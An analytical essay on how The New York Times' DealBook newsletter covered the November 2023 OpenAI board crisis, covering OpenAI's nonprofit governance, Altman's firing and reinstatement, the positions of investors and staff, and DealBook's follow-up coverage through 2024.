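# How the DealBook newsletter covered the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

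## DealBook, OpenAI's structure and the five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board governed a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity and which controlled a business in which Microsoft had invested about $13 billion. DealBook, the business and finance newsletter of The New York Times, covered the crisis in its issues of 20 to 22 November and returned to it in later issues and at its annual conference, the DealBook Summit.

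Andrew Ross Sorkin, a Times journalist, started DealBook in 2001 and is still its editor-at-large, according to *About Andrew* on his website. He writes it with a team. Ravi Mattu was in charge from 2022 to 2024, including during the OpenAI crisis, according to a list of DealBook's editors by Roush, who covers business journalism for the site Talking Biz News. When The Times expanded DealBook in 2010, it aimed the newsletter at top executives and other decision-makers, as RTTNews' *New York Times Expands DealBook Franchise* reported at the time. Sorkin described a similar audience to Feed Me and said that many people who have appeared on stage at the DealBook Summit read the newsletter every morning. He also co-anchors CNBC's morning program, *Squawk Box*. He therefore meets chief executives as sources, guests and subscribers, which helps explain his access to them and is also a reason to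 look closely at how he treats them.

DealBook is mainly a weekday newsletter, with a separate weekend edition. *NY Times names new Dealbook editors* (Roush, 2021) reprints a staff announcement that says a news editor plans, assigns and edits the weekday issue and also writes for it. *Hirsch explains how Dealbook at NY Times works* (Roush, 2025) summarizes an account by Lauren Hirsch, a DealBook reporter. She said that the team picks the day's biggest business news that corporate executives care about, and that a DealBook "take" draws on how people in the room talk about that news when they speak honestly. An issue combines the team's own reporting, work by Times colleagues, and analysis of what the news means for companies and investors, so a fact in DealBook may have come from a technology reporter elsewhere at the paper.

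### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a nonprofit and tax-exempt charity under Delaware law. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes the purposes in its certificate of incorporation, which were to research, develop and distribute AI technology that "will benefit the public". A charity has no shareholders, so it can't sell stock to raise money, and nobody can buy control of it.

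By 2019 OpenAI wanted billions of dollars for computing and staff, far more than donors were likely to give. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit. Investors and employees could hold stakes in this subsidiary and earn returns up to a limit they agreed on in advance. For the first investors the limit was 100 times their money, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

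By 2023 the arrangement had several layers, but control ran in one direction. The nonprofit owned a small management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which ran the for-profit entities on its behalf. Employees and outside investors held their interests in one of those entities, and that entity owned most of the operating company that built and sold the products. Microsoft had its minority interest in the operating company. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, trace the same chain and conclude that its designers meant to give the nonprofit the final say. (OpenAI dropped the caps in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests.)

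Six people sat on the nonprofit board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The board had eight members in March 2019, including the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, who left in March 2023 because his investments might conflict with the role. With only six members, four votes made a majority, so the three outside directors could remove Altman if Sutskever joined them.

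Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in $13 billion by the time of the crisis, according to *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023). Fan and Nguyen note that much of this was cloud computing rather than cash. In return Microsoft got licenses to OpenAI's technology and a share of future profits, which The Fletcher School describes as capped at 100 times its initial investment. The licenses did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had built such a system.

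Despite its investment, Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote. In an ordinary startup, the lead investors take board seats, which let them hire and fire the chief executive. OpenAI's other backers, including the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, had no say either. Some later accounts give Microsoft an observer's seat on the board, but it got that seat only after Altman's return. In November 2023 Microsoft did have practical leverage. OpenAI's models ran on its computers, and as Confino pointed out, it could threaten to cut off access to them. Karen Brenner of New York University told him that investors without formal rights still "have a lot to say because they provide the capital".

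### The Charter and the directors' duties

OpenAI set out its principles in a Charter, which it had "recently published" when Clark (2018) presented it to Congress on OpenAI's behalf that April. The Charter's best-known sentence is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI also promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping it, a term few investors in an ordinary company would accept.

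A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit or, in a nonprofit, for its stated purpose. The law firm Foley & Lardner explained in January 2024 that Delaware's duty of care requires directors to inform themselves reasonably before they decide, and its duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Delaware courts hold directors of nonprofits, which have no stockholders, to largely the same standards. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz write that the OpenAI directors' duties ran to the nonprofit "in light of its charitable purposes". On that reading, the Charter's sentence about humanity describes the purpose the directors already had to serve, without giving humanity a right to sue them.

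Foley & Lardner, however, doubted that the law let the board pursue the interests of "all of humanity", which are hard to ascertain, to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees. But the investors and employees had agreed to come second. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI wrote that all of them signed agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and that the paperwork opened with a large purple box to that effect. The operating company's agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The April 2023 agreement of Aestas (2023), a holding company through which staff held interests, opens with a similar notice that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit and that the company might never make one. Not For Private Gain, an open letter on OpenAI's later restructuring, adds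 that the operating company's agreement rewrote its managers' duties to put the charitable mission above all else.

So the directors had good grounds for ranking the mission above returns, as anyone who had read the first page of the contract knew. But a board can serve the right purpose and still breach its duty of care by deciding in haste or on too little information. Foley & Lardner also raised that possibility, citing the surprise dismissal, Brockman's exclusion from the deliberations and the lack of preparation for what followed, but said the answer depended on facts not yet public.

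### From the firing to the return

OpenAI announced the dismissal on Friday, 17 November. The directors wrote that after "a deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board's work (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman had not been at the meeting. The board announced that he would give up the chairmanship but keep his job, and he quit later that afternoon, as TheWrap reported in *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*.

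Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before the public did. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the same day that the company remained committed to the partnership and to "Mira and the team", and that a long-term agreement gave it full access to everything it needed. Nadella (2023) collected his posts in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, and the one from Friday seems meant mostly to reassure Microsoft's customers.

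On Saturday news outlets reported that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. The talks failed. Murati pushed to rehire both men in different roles, according to a Bloomberg report that Confino cites, but on Sunday, 19 November, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. He was the second interim chief in three days. Late that evening Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. (It was already Monday on the East Coast, and many accounts give that date.)

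Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go together. On Monday, 20 November, they published a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had once sat on OpenAI's board. According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". If the staff's account is accurate, the remark follows the Charter's logic to its end, and it is easy to see why employees took it badly.

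Published figures differ because the number of signers grew through the day. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported about 500 at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. The next day, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 of about 770 employees, or roughly 94%. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier and now wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

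It is harder to say how much the letter proves about the board, because many of the signers had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer, in which employees could sell existing shares to investors at a set price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The firing put that sale in doubt. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that the protest would have meant more from people with no interest in cashing in. That seems right, though an employee who sincerely thought the board incompetent would have signed too, and we can't tell the two motives apart from the number of signatures. The letter did show that the directors could not carry out their decision and keep a working company.

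The board still held out for another day. It was ready to test whether employees would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman's ousting* (2023), while venture investors explored legal action to force a reversal. It is not obvious what the investors could have sued for, since they had no votes to remove a director and had agreed that their interests would not come first.

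Shortly after 10 p.m. in San Francisco on Tuesday, 21 November, early Wednesday in New York, OpenAI posted that it had agreed in principle on Altman's return with "a new initial board". Taylor would chair it, with Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat, as the other members. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board*, noted that the old board had still given no specific reasons for the firing.

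Nadella had told Bloomberg on Monday that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes in OpenAI's governance. He called the new board a first step toward "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". In messages to staff later that month, Altman and Taylor announced that Microsoft would join the board as a non-voting observer and that a committee of directors would oversee an independent review of the events. On 8 December Taylor announced that the law firm WilmerHale would conduct the review.

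## The three newsletters of 20 to 22 November 2023

The board confronted Altman on a video call at noon on Friday, 17 November (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023, *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry*). DealBook usually goes out in the early morning, so its first weekday issue on the crisis came on Monday, 20 November, with the subject line "A.I.'s new order". "A.I.'s governance problem" followed on Tuesday and "OpenAI goes back to the future" on Wednesday, each shortly after 8 a.m. in New York. An online archive of the newsletter lists no issue about OpenAI for Saturday, 18 or 25 November, but it is selective and may have left one out.

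The descriptions of the three issues below are based on that archive's machine-written summaries, which are two or three sentences each. The summaries are enough to show an issue's main subject and general stance, but they don't name the people DealBook quoted or show how many paragraphs it gave to the nonprofit's mission, Microsoft, the investors or the staff.

### Monday: "A.I.'s new order"

On Monday morning the news that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft was only hours old. Term Sheet, Fortune's newsletter on venture capital and private equity, came out at 7:53 a.m. without it. *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired* (Mathews, 2023) covered events only up to Shear's appointment. DealBook went out 17 minutes after Term Sheet and included the Microsoft move. According to the summary, DealBook presented the episode as a power struggle that had changed who led the AI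 industry, blamed governance failures and divisions inside OpenAI, and raised the question of who would control the technology from then on.

The subject line fit that morning's news, because Microsoft seemed to have acquired OpenAI's leaders without buying OpenAI. Microsoft's shares rose nearly 2% before the market opened, according to Bonnell and O'Brien (2023) of the Associated Press, and an analyst at Wedbush Securities wrote that the company was now in an even stronger position on AI. The shares closed at a record $377.44. Part of that rise was relief, because Altman's departure had rattled Microsoft's investors, as The New York Times' *Microsoft’s Stock Recovers After Hiring OpenAI Outcasts* (2023) reported the same day.

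Other outlets also saw Microsoft as the winner, including some that gave OpenAI's mission more prominence. Anchorage Daily News' *The idea of OpenAI is dead* (2023) put Microsoft "in the driver's seat" in its headline, but opened with the founders' hope that a nonprofit could put ethics before profits and safety before a race to sell the technology. Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, doubted that Microsoft had won much. She wrote that it would have to build a research organization around Altman and Brockman, and could lose part of its investment if OpenAI lost its staff and failed to meet its contracts. Her caution has held up better than the subject line, since the new arrangement lasted about two days before both men returned to OpenAI.

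On Monday morning, nobody outside the boardroom could yet explain the firing, and it wasn't clear how many employees would follow Altman. The staff's letter to the board came out that day, but the summary of Monday's issue doesn't mention it.

### Tuesday: "A.I.'s governance problem"

By Tuesday morning nearly all of OpenAI's staff had signed the letter, and DealBook turned from Microsoft's apparent victory to OpenAI's structure. According to the summary, the newsletter traced the crisis to the combination of a nonprofit parent and a for-profit business, and saw the episode as a sign of weak oversight at leading AI companies in general.

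Much of the business press blamed the structure too. Mathews had written on Monday that an arrangement meant to limit any one company's control over AGI had "backfired". A week before the firing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had promoted the same arrangement at a conference in Paris. He asked whether people would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company that one person entirely controls, a dig at Meta. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* opened with his remark and said that OpenAI's governance now looked rather less attractive.

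That diagnosis seems too quick, because on paper the structure worked as its designers intended: the directors could remove a chief executive whom every large investor wanted to keep. But they lacked the practical means to enforce their decision. Mathews quoted her colleague Jeremy Kahn, who had argued on Sunday that OpenAI had in effect handed Microsoft control by taking most of its cash and computing power from the company, regardless of the legal documents. Kahn added that if the directors asked Altman to return and then resigned, they would prove that the structure had failed.

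Matt Levine, a finance columnist at Bloomberg, made a similar argument on Monday, and Fortune (2023) quoted it the next day. "The board has all the governance rights, and the investors have none", he wrote, but the investors had the money. The directors could go on running OpenAI's legal entities forever, but if everyone left for Microsoft, "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?" On this view, the directors would have needed a second supplier of computing power, or a staff with less reason to follow Altman, for their decision to stand. New bylaws or a better organization chart would not have saved it.

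Some investors blamed the directors instead. By Sunday the hedge fund Third Point, which had Microsoft among its largest holdings, had complained of "stunningly poor governance" by OpenAI's board, according to a brief item that ran alongside The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. The word "governance" in DealBook's subject line can mean either the rules or how the directors used them. Going by the summaries, Monday's issue focused more on failures inside OpenAI, and Tuesday's more on its structure. Altman's conduct wasn't the main problem in either.

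### What investors stood to lose, and whether they could sue

Thrive Capital's planned tender offer valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which indicates how much was at risk. Tong, Hu and Godoy reported in *Exclusive-OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO’s abrupt firing* that Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit operating company, other investors and employees together owned another 49%, and the nonprofit owned 2%. At Thrive's valuation, Microsoft's share would have been worth about $42 billion on paper, more than three times the $13 billion it had invested, and the nonprofit's share would have been worth less than $2 billion.

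These sums are rough. The nonprofit's 2% understates its interest if OpenAI ever became enormously profitable, because the nonprofit was entitled to everything above the investors' caps. Still, the arrangement looked lopsided financially, since the nonprofit had nearly all the formal power but only a small share of the value that could be priced in November 2023.

The $86 billion deal was a private tender offer, not a planned initial public offering as Columbia Journalism Review described it. For most employees, it was the only way to turn their shares into cash; Foley & Lardner (2024) described the shares as "otherwise untradeable". The deal was back on track within days of Altman's return. The Times later reported that OpenAI had completed it at a valuation of $80 billion or more, almost triple its valuation less than ten months earlier.

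The venture firms had less money at stake than Microsoft and fewer ways to protect it. Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive had invested hundreds of millions of dollars. Mathews explained that venture investors had bought their shares through tender offers, and one investor told her that nobody had warned them of the firing. Fortune had reviewed investment materials from earlier that year and found nothing like a "key man" clause, which gives investors certain rights if a named executive leaves.

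Microsoft's offer to Altman made the venture firms' position worse. Beltran (2023), in *OpenAI’s investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*, pointed out on Tuesday that the firms might have been ready to fund a new company under Altman and Brockman, but couldn't if the two men stayed at Microsoft. On Monday Microsoft's shareholders had a record share price, while the venture firms might lose everything they had invested, so it is misleading to treat "the investors" as one side in the dispute.

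Some investors were exploring legal action against the board. Beltran wrote that "personally, I don't blame the VCs". The law professors whom Reuters consulted thought a suit would probably fail. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut said "there is nobody exactly who is in the seat of an injured investor". The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit, and such duties leave a lot of room in choosing who runs the organization. Paul Weitzel of the University of Nebraska added that OpenAI's use of a limited liability company as its operating arm could narrow those duties further. Even if investors found a way into court, he expected them to have a "weak case", since the law gives companies broad latitude to make business decisions that turn out badly. "You can fire visionary founders," he said, as Apple had done with Steve Jobs.

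The investors' best argument was probably that the directors might have acted without enough care, a point Foley & Lardner raised in January. But a court would have taken months to hear it, and OpenAI could have lost most of its staff in a week. Threatening to sue made sense mainly as a way to frighten the directors, which the employees were already doing more effectively. Myers thought the employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists did.

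### Wednesday: "OpenAI goes back to the future"

DealBook's Wednesday issue went out about seven hours after OpenAI announced the agreement on Altman's return. By that morning, Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) had reported that the deal included a plan for an independent investigation. According to the summary, DealBook treated the outcome as a decisive victory for leaders who wanted to commercialize AI over safety-centered governance. It left open what would happen to oversight at OpenAI and whether Microsoft would gain influence there.

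Several facts support that reading. Two of the departing directors, Toner and McCauley, had worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and was an early funder of research on AI's long-term dangers. Altman had his job back, and the employees could again expect to sell their shares. Microsoft also did well, as Meyer (2023) argued in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, published in Data Sheet, Fortune's technology newsletter, a few hours after DealBook appeared. Microsoft kept its partner and no longer had to build a rival laboratory for Altman.

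"Decisive" was still too strong. D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had voted to remove Altman, kept his board seat, while Altman and Brockman lost theirs and Altman faced an investigation into his conduct. (In the summary, the directors who fired Altman leave, with no exception for D'Angelo, but that may be the summarizer's mistake rather than DealBook's.) A week later, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* gave the old directors some credit for this outcome. In it, the technology journalist Casey Newton agreed with the common view that they had overplayed their hand and explained themselves terribly, but he thought they had managed to put a new governance structure in place.

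The subject line fits the return of Altman and Brockman well enough, but it fits the new board less well, because nobody knew on Wednesday whether that board would be weaker or stronger than the old one. It had only three members, who had not yet chosen the rest.

### Commercial speed against safety

DealBook's explanation of the firing seems to have changed between Monday and Tuesday. According to the summary of Monday's issue, the board removed Altman for a lack of candor, the reason it had given publicly. According to the summary of Tuesday's issue, it removed him over the speed of commercialization. The summaries may exaggerate the difference, but the second explanation was common that week, and it made the story much easier to follow by adding a disagreement about AI to the argument over jobs and board seats.

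The directors had never given that reason, and OpenAI's executives denied it. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything in OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". On Sunday evening Shear wrote on X that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that". Newton quoted both statements on Monday in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Shear's denial had been public for more than a day when DealBook's Tuesday issue went out.

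Neither man was present when the board decided to fire Altman. Lightcap was an executive trying to calm a company in uproar. Shear was in a better position to know, since the directors had just hired him and had good reason to tell him why the job was open, but he gave no details. His first sentence rules out a *specific* disagreement, such as a quarrel over whether to release a particular model, but not a general loss of trust in how Altman was handling risk. The words "completely different" are harder to reconcile with a dispute about safety. Anyone who thinks such a dispute led to the firing has to suppose that Shear was mistaken or was choosing his words for an anxious staff.

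People closer to the decision also gave evidence for the safety reading. Fortune (2023) relayed a Bloomberg report that Sutskever and Altman had disagreed about how fast OpenAI was commercializing potentially dangerous capabilities and how it should protect the public. At a staff meeting after the firing, Sutskever said the removal was necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity", which some employees took as a reference to the pace of development. Earlier in November, OpenAI had announced GPTs, custom chatbots that were a first step toward software that acts on a user's behalf, and the release reportedly infuriated Sutskever. De Vynck and colleagues found employees who saw Altman's drive to make OpenAI the leading business in AI as a betrayal of its mission. The Times reported in an explainer, which Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *What Happened in the World of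 Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduced, that the director who joined three others to form the majority, evidently Sutskever, had thought Altman was paying too little attention to AI's potential harms.

But Sutskever was one of four directors who turned against Altman, and his worries don't necessarily explain why the other three, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, did so. On Tuesday The Times also reported a dispute between Altman and Toner from before the firing, which suggested another possible motive, a struggle over who would sit on the board. A venture capitalist, musing to Beltran, offered a wilder theory that someone had orchestrated the firing to get OpenAI's corporate structure overturned.

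Candor and safety were also less separate than the headlines suggested. The directors had to judge whether OpenAI was building AI in a way that served its mission, and they depended on Altman for much of what they knew. If he misled them, they couldn't do that job, whether or not they disagreed with him about any product. This is the most plausible way to reconcile the board's statement, Shear's denial and Sutskever's remark. It is also close to what The Times reported in December, in an article the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. The article said that the directors believed Altman had been dishonest, and that the firing followed years of tension between people alarmed by AI and people who saw a fortune in it. If the summary of DealBook's Tuesday issue is fair, its readers would have come away knowing about the tension but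 not about the alleged dishonesty.

### The board's mission in other commentary

Of that week's commentators, Newton discussed the directors' duty most fully, though he concluded that they had got almost everything wrong. Less than two months earlier he had asked Toner on stage whether she would really use her power to halt OpenAI's work on AGI, and she had not given him a clear answer. On Monday he explained why the founders had given a board that power. They had considered a government project and a venture-backed startup, but chose a nonprofit because they did not want one profit-seeking company to control superintelligence. He argued that the directors were supposed to disregard money when it conflicted with safe development. He also thought they had a duty to keep the institution alive and had "failed entirely" to do so.

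Newton also treated Altman's conduct as a governance question. While running OpenAI, Altman was launching the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, raising a venture fund and seeking billions of dollars for a new company to make AI chips. Many founders run several companies at once, but a chip company could speed up AI development, and OpenAI's mission called for caution. Newton saw an obvious conflict of interest and wanted to know what Altman had told the board about it. This question connects the board's complaint about candor to a specific business venture. The summaries of DealBook's three issues contain no similar question.

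*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* later argued that the press had covered the wrong protagonist, and that the nonprofit and its charitable purposes should have been "the star of the show". That criticism applies only partly to DealBook. None of its three subject lines names Altman, and Tuesday's issue made the nonprofit's place in the structure its main subject. But DealBook seems to have treated the nonprofit chiefly as a source of trouble. The summaries mention neither the Charter nor the duty to humanity, though this is weak evidence because they are so short. That emphasis would suit a newsletter for executives and investors, most of whom would want to know first whether a board like this could surprise them too.

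DealBook widened the story to the whole industry faster than other business coverage did. Almost every business account that week covered the investors' lack of power, Microsoft's strong position and OpenAI's odd structure. Term Sheet, which is written for people who make venture deals, focused on OpenAI's backers and their losses. Levine wrote about the gap between legal control and real power. By Tuesday DealBook was also asking about oversight at other AI companies, a question that would still matter after OpenAI had a chief executive again.

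Commentators disagreed about what to call the episode. Several outlets described it as a failed coup. Biddle objected in *For OpenAI's CEO, the rules don't apply* that a coup is an illegitimate seizure of power, and OpenAI's directors already had the authority to dismiss Altman. She was right about the law, but people kept using the word, probably because most of those following the story had thought of OpenAI as Altman's company.

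## DealBook's follow-up coverage, from the 2023 summit to the 2026 summit

### Elon Musk at the 2023 summit

Sorkin interviewed Elon Musk on stage at the DealBook Summit on 29 November 2023, a week after OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Musk had helped found OpenAI and recruited Sutskever from Google. By 2023 he was building a competitor, xAI. According to Rev's transcript (2023), he and Sorkin got to OpenAI 45 minutes in and discussed it for about five minutes.

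Sorkin asked what Musk thought of the past two weeks, and Musk replied with a history of OpenAI. He said its founders had wanted a counterweight to Google, whose co-founder Larry Page did not, in Musk's view, care about AI safety. He had meant OpenAI to be open source, and now thought it should be renamed "super closed source for maximum profit AI". He couldn't see how a nonprofit had become a for-profit corporation worth $90 billion, and asked, "Is this legal?" Sorkin moved on to Sutskever without addressing the question, although an obvious reply was that the nonprofit still controlled the business and had just dismissed its chief executive.

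When they discussed the firing, Sorkin suggested that Sutskever was "apparently, saying something is very wrong". Musk said that Sutskever had "a strong moral compass" and that the world should know why he had wanted Altman out. Musk had tried to reach Sutskever without success and had found nobody who knew the reason. He asked whether Sorkin had, and Sorkin replied, "I think we are all still trying to find out." Musk then argued that if the reason was serious, the public should hear it, and if it wasn't, the board should resign. Most of the board was already leaving. Neither man mentioned the directors' published reason, that Altman had not been consistently candid with them.

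Musk then said he was concerned about "some dangerous element of AI that they've created". Sorkin interjected, "Discovered," and added, "You think they've discovered something." Musk said that would be his guess. He was a competitor of OpenAI and had just admitted that he knew nobody with the facts, and Sorkin had supplied the guess's most striking word, "discovered". Sorkin next asked about the progress of Musk's own AI work. He didn't ask what the discovery might be, or whether Musk stood to gain from suspicion of OpenAI. Toner soon gave The Wall Street Journal a less dramatic explanation, saying the firing "wasn't about AI safety, it was about a lack of trust". On 9 December, Fortune (2023) reported her explanation alongside Musk's remarks.

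Sorkin had pressed Musk harder a few minutes earlier about Starlink, his satellite internet service. He asked whether Musk should be making such consequential decisions at all and whether anybody had leverage over him. OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit board over the company out of much the same worry. Personal Learnings' *DealBook*, an archive with machine-written summaries, describes the newsletter's coverage of Musk as consistently skeptical of arrangements that let one person pick his own board. OpenAI's directors had just shown that Altman did not control them. Sorkin could have asked Musk whether he wanted boards like that at OpenAI or Tesla.

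### Altman's candor

DealBook returned to the directors' stated reason on 29 February 2024, in "Opening up OpenAI". The Wall Street Journal had reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, was looking into the affair. DealBook wrote that the directors' accusation about candor made the agency's involvement "practically a given". It also relayed that federal prosecutors in Manhattan were asking questions, and that WilmerHale had interviewed executives and directors and might report to the new board within weeks.

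According to DealBook, the SEC was investigating whether Altman had misled investors. Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) summarized the same Wall Street Journal article more cautiously, reporting that the SEC wanted to know whether anyone had misled OpenAI's investors and was studying Altman's internal communications. The agency had sent OpenAI a subpoena in December.

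The SEC was asking whether investors had been misled, while the directors had complained that Altman was not candid with the board. A chief executive can mislead a board without deceiving investors, and a charity's directors would have reason to dismiss him for it. DealBook didn't explain this difference and treated the inquiries mostly as a business risk for Altman, coming at "an inopportune time" when he was seeking money from the Middle East to make AI chips.

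DealBook ended its item about regulators by writing that the chip project, "and more specifically the secrecy around it", was one of the reasons the directors had fired Altman. That sentence explains more about the firing than anything in the summaries of the November issues. It answers part of Casey Newton's question about what Altman had told the board of his outside ventures, and it makes the complaint about candor more specific. However, DealBook gave no source for the statement.

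### The founding mission

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman on the day that issue came out. DealBook covered the suit the next morning in "Musk wages war on OpenAI". It recalled the question he had raised about legality at the summit and described the dispute as being over "who controls a hugely transformative technology". It also quoted OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, under which the organization is not "organized for the private gain of any person", and reported that Musk had given OpenAI more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020. His lawyers called OpenAI a "de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft.

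DealBook also gave readers reasons to doubt Musk's motives, context that had been missing on stage three months earlier. The Times had reported that he tried to take control of OpenAI in 2017 and make it a commercial venture that worked with Tesla, and he now had his own AI company.

On Saturday, 2 March, Ephrat Livni and Lauren Hirsch went through the legal problems in "Musk v. Altman", starting with standing, the right to bring a case. Peter Molk of the University of Florida explained that generally only a state attorney general can sue a nonprofit for abandoning its mission, which was probably why Musk's lawyers had presented the case as a breach of contract. The lawyers then had to show that a contract existed, which they were trying to do using conversations and documents. Noah Feldman of Harvard, who had advised OpenAI's rival Anthropic on its governance, found "a hole you can drive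 a truck through" in the alleged contract, because OpenAI had promised to open its work to the public only "when applicable".

Musk's lawyers also wanted the court to find that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, was already AGI, which would put it outside Microsoft's license. The law has no test for AGI, and DealBook had noted the day before that other experts thought GPT-4 fell far short of it. Eric Talley of Columbia thought Musk could at most hope to recover his $44 million. He said an order to rearrange OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft would commit the court to "a multiyear babysitting relationship".

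Of the issues whose text is available, this one deals best with the board's duty to its mission, because Livni and Hirsch asked who could enforce that duty. If Molk was right, a donor generally could not. Musk's claim of breach of fiduciary duty also faced the problem that he had sued in California, while Delaware courts traditionally hear such claims. That left the directors and the attorneys general. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had already asked California's attorney general to seek OpenAI's dissolution, and Joseph Grundfest of Stanford saw "a more than trivial overlap" between its petition and Musk's suit. Livni and Hirsch also wrote that the firing had raised the question of whether the for-profit arm could gradually move away from the nonprofit's obligations. DealBook was now considering the business as a threat to the nonprofit, whereas in November, going by the summaries, it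 had treated the nonprofit as a source of instability for the business.

DealBook's wording did not keep up with its analysis. It called the firing a "coup" on 29 February, a "mutiny" on 2 March and a "rebellion" on 15 May, as if the directors had been Altman's subordinates.

### Safety

Sutskever left OpenAI on 14 May 2024, as did Jan Leike. The two had led the "superalignment" team, which was responsible for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. DealBook's issue the next day had the subject line "OpenAI's plot twist", and The Times put it online as *A Big Plot Twist at OpenAI*. DealBook's main conclusion was that Altman was "in the driver's seat" and that the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was regarded as his ally.

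In his farewell statement, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". DealBook also called this "in some ways a validation" of Altman's approach of fast innovation and commercialization. That reads far too much into a farewell statement. People who leave a company they helped found usually wish it well, and the two leaders of OpenAI's main long-term safety team had just quit on the same day. That morning, *OpenAI's chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster* (Moon, 2024) quoted a passage from The Atlantic expressing the opposite view, a fear that Sutskever's failed attempt had made it more likely that a "profit-driven conglomerate" would build the first super-dangerous AI.

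The issue also got some of the history wrong. It said "a slew" of employees resigned in protest in November, when nearly all of them had only threatened to. It also said the superalignment team was created after Altman's return, but OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023. The second mistake matters more because it makes the team look like something Sutskever won after the crisis. OpenAI had made that commitment before the crisis, and both of the team's leaders were now leaving.

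Leike then criticized OpenAI publicly, and Altman and Brockman answered him on X on Saturday, 18 May. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quoted their reply, in which they wrote that it "isn't easy" to work out how to make a new technology safe. They rejected the charge that OpenAI was rushing products to market. DealBook's subject line on Monday, 20 May, was "Safety check at OpenAI". Within five days, Leike's criticism had made DealBook's remark about validation hard to defend, but the subject line alone doesn't show whether DealBook withdrew it.

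### Profit and Microsoft

Three later issues had subject lines about OpenAI's business. The subject lines and the news at the time indicate what DealBook was following, but not what it concluded.

"We are not a normal company", published on 26 September 2024, took its title from Altman's note about the sudden resignation of Mira Murati, who had been interim chief executive in November 2023. OpenAI was by then planning to restructure, and news outlets reported that week that the nonprofit would lose control of the business.

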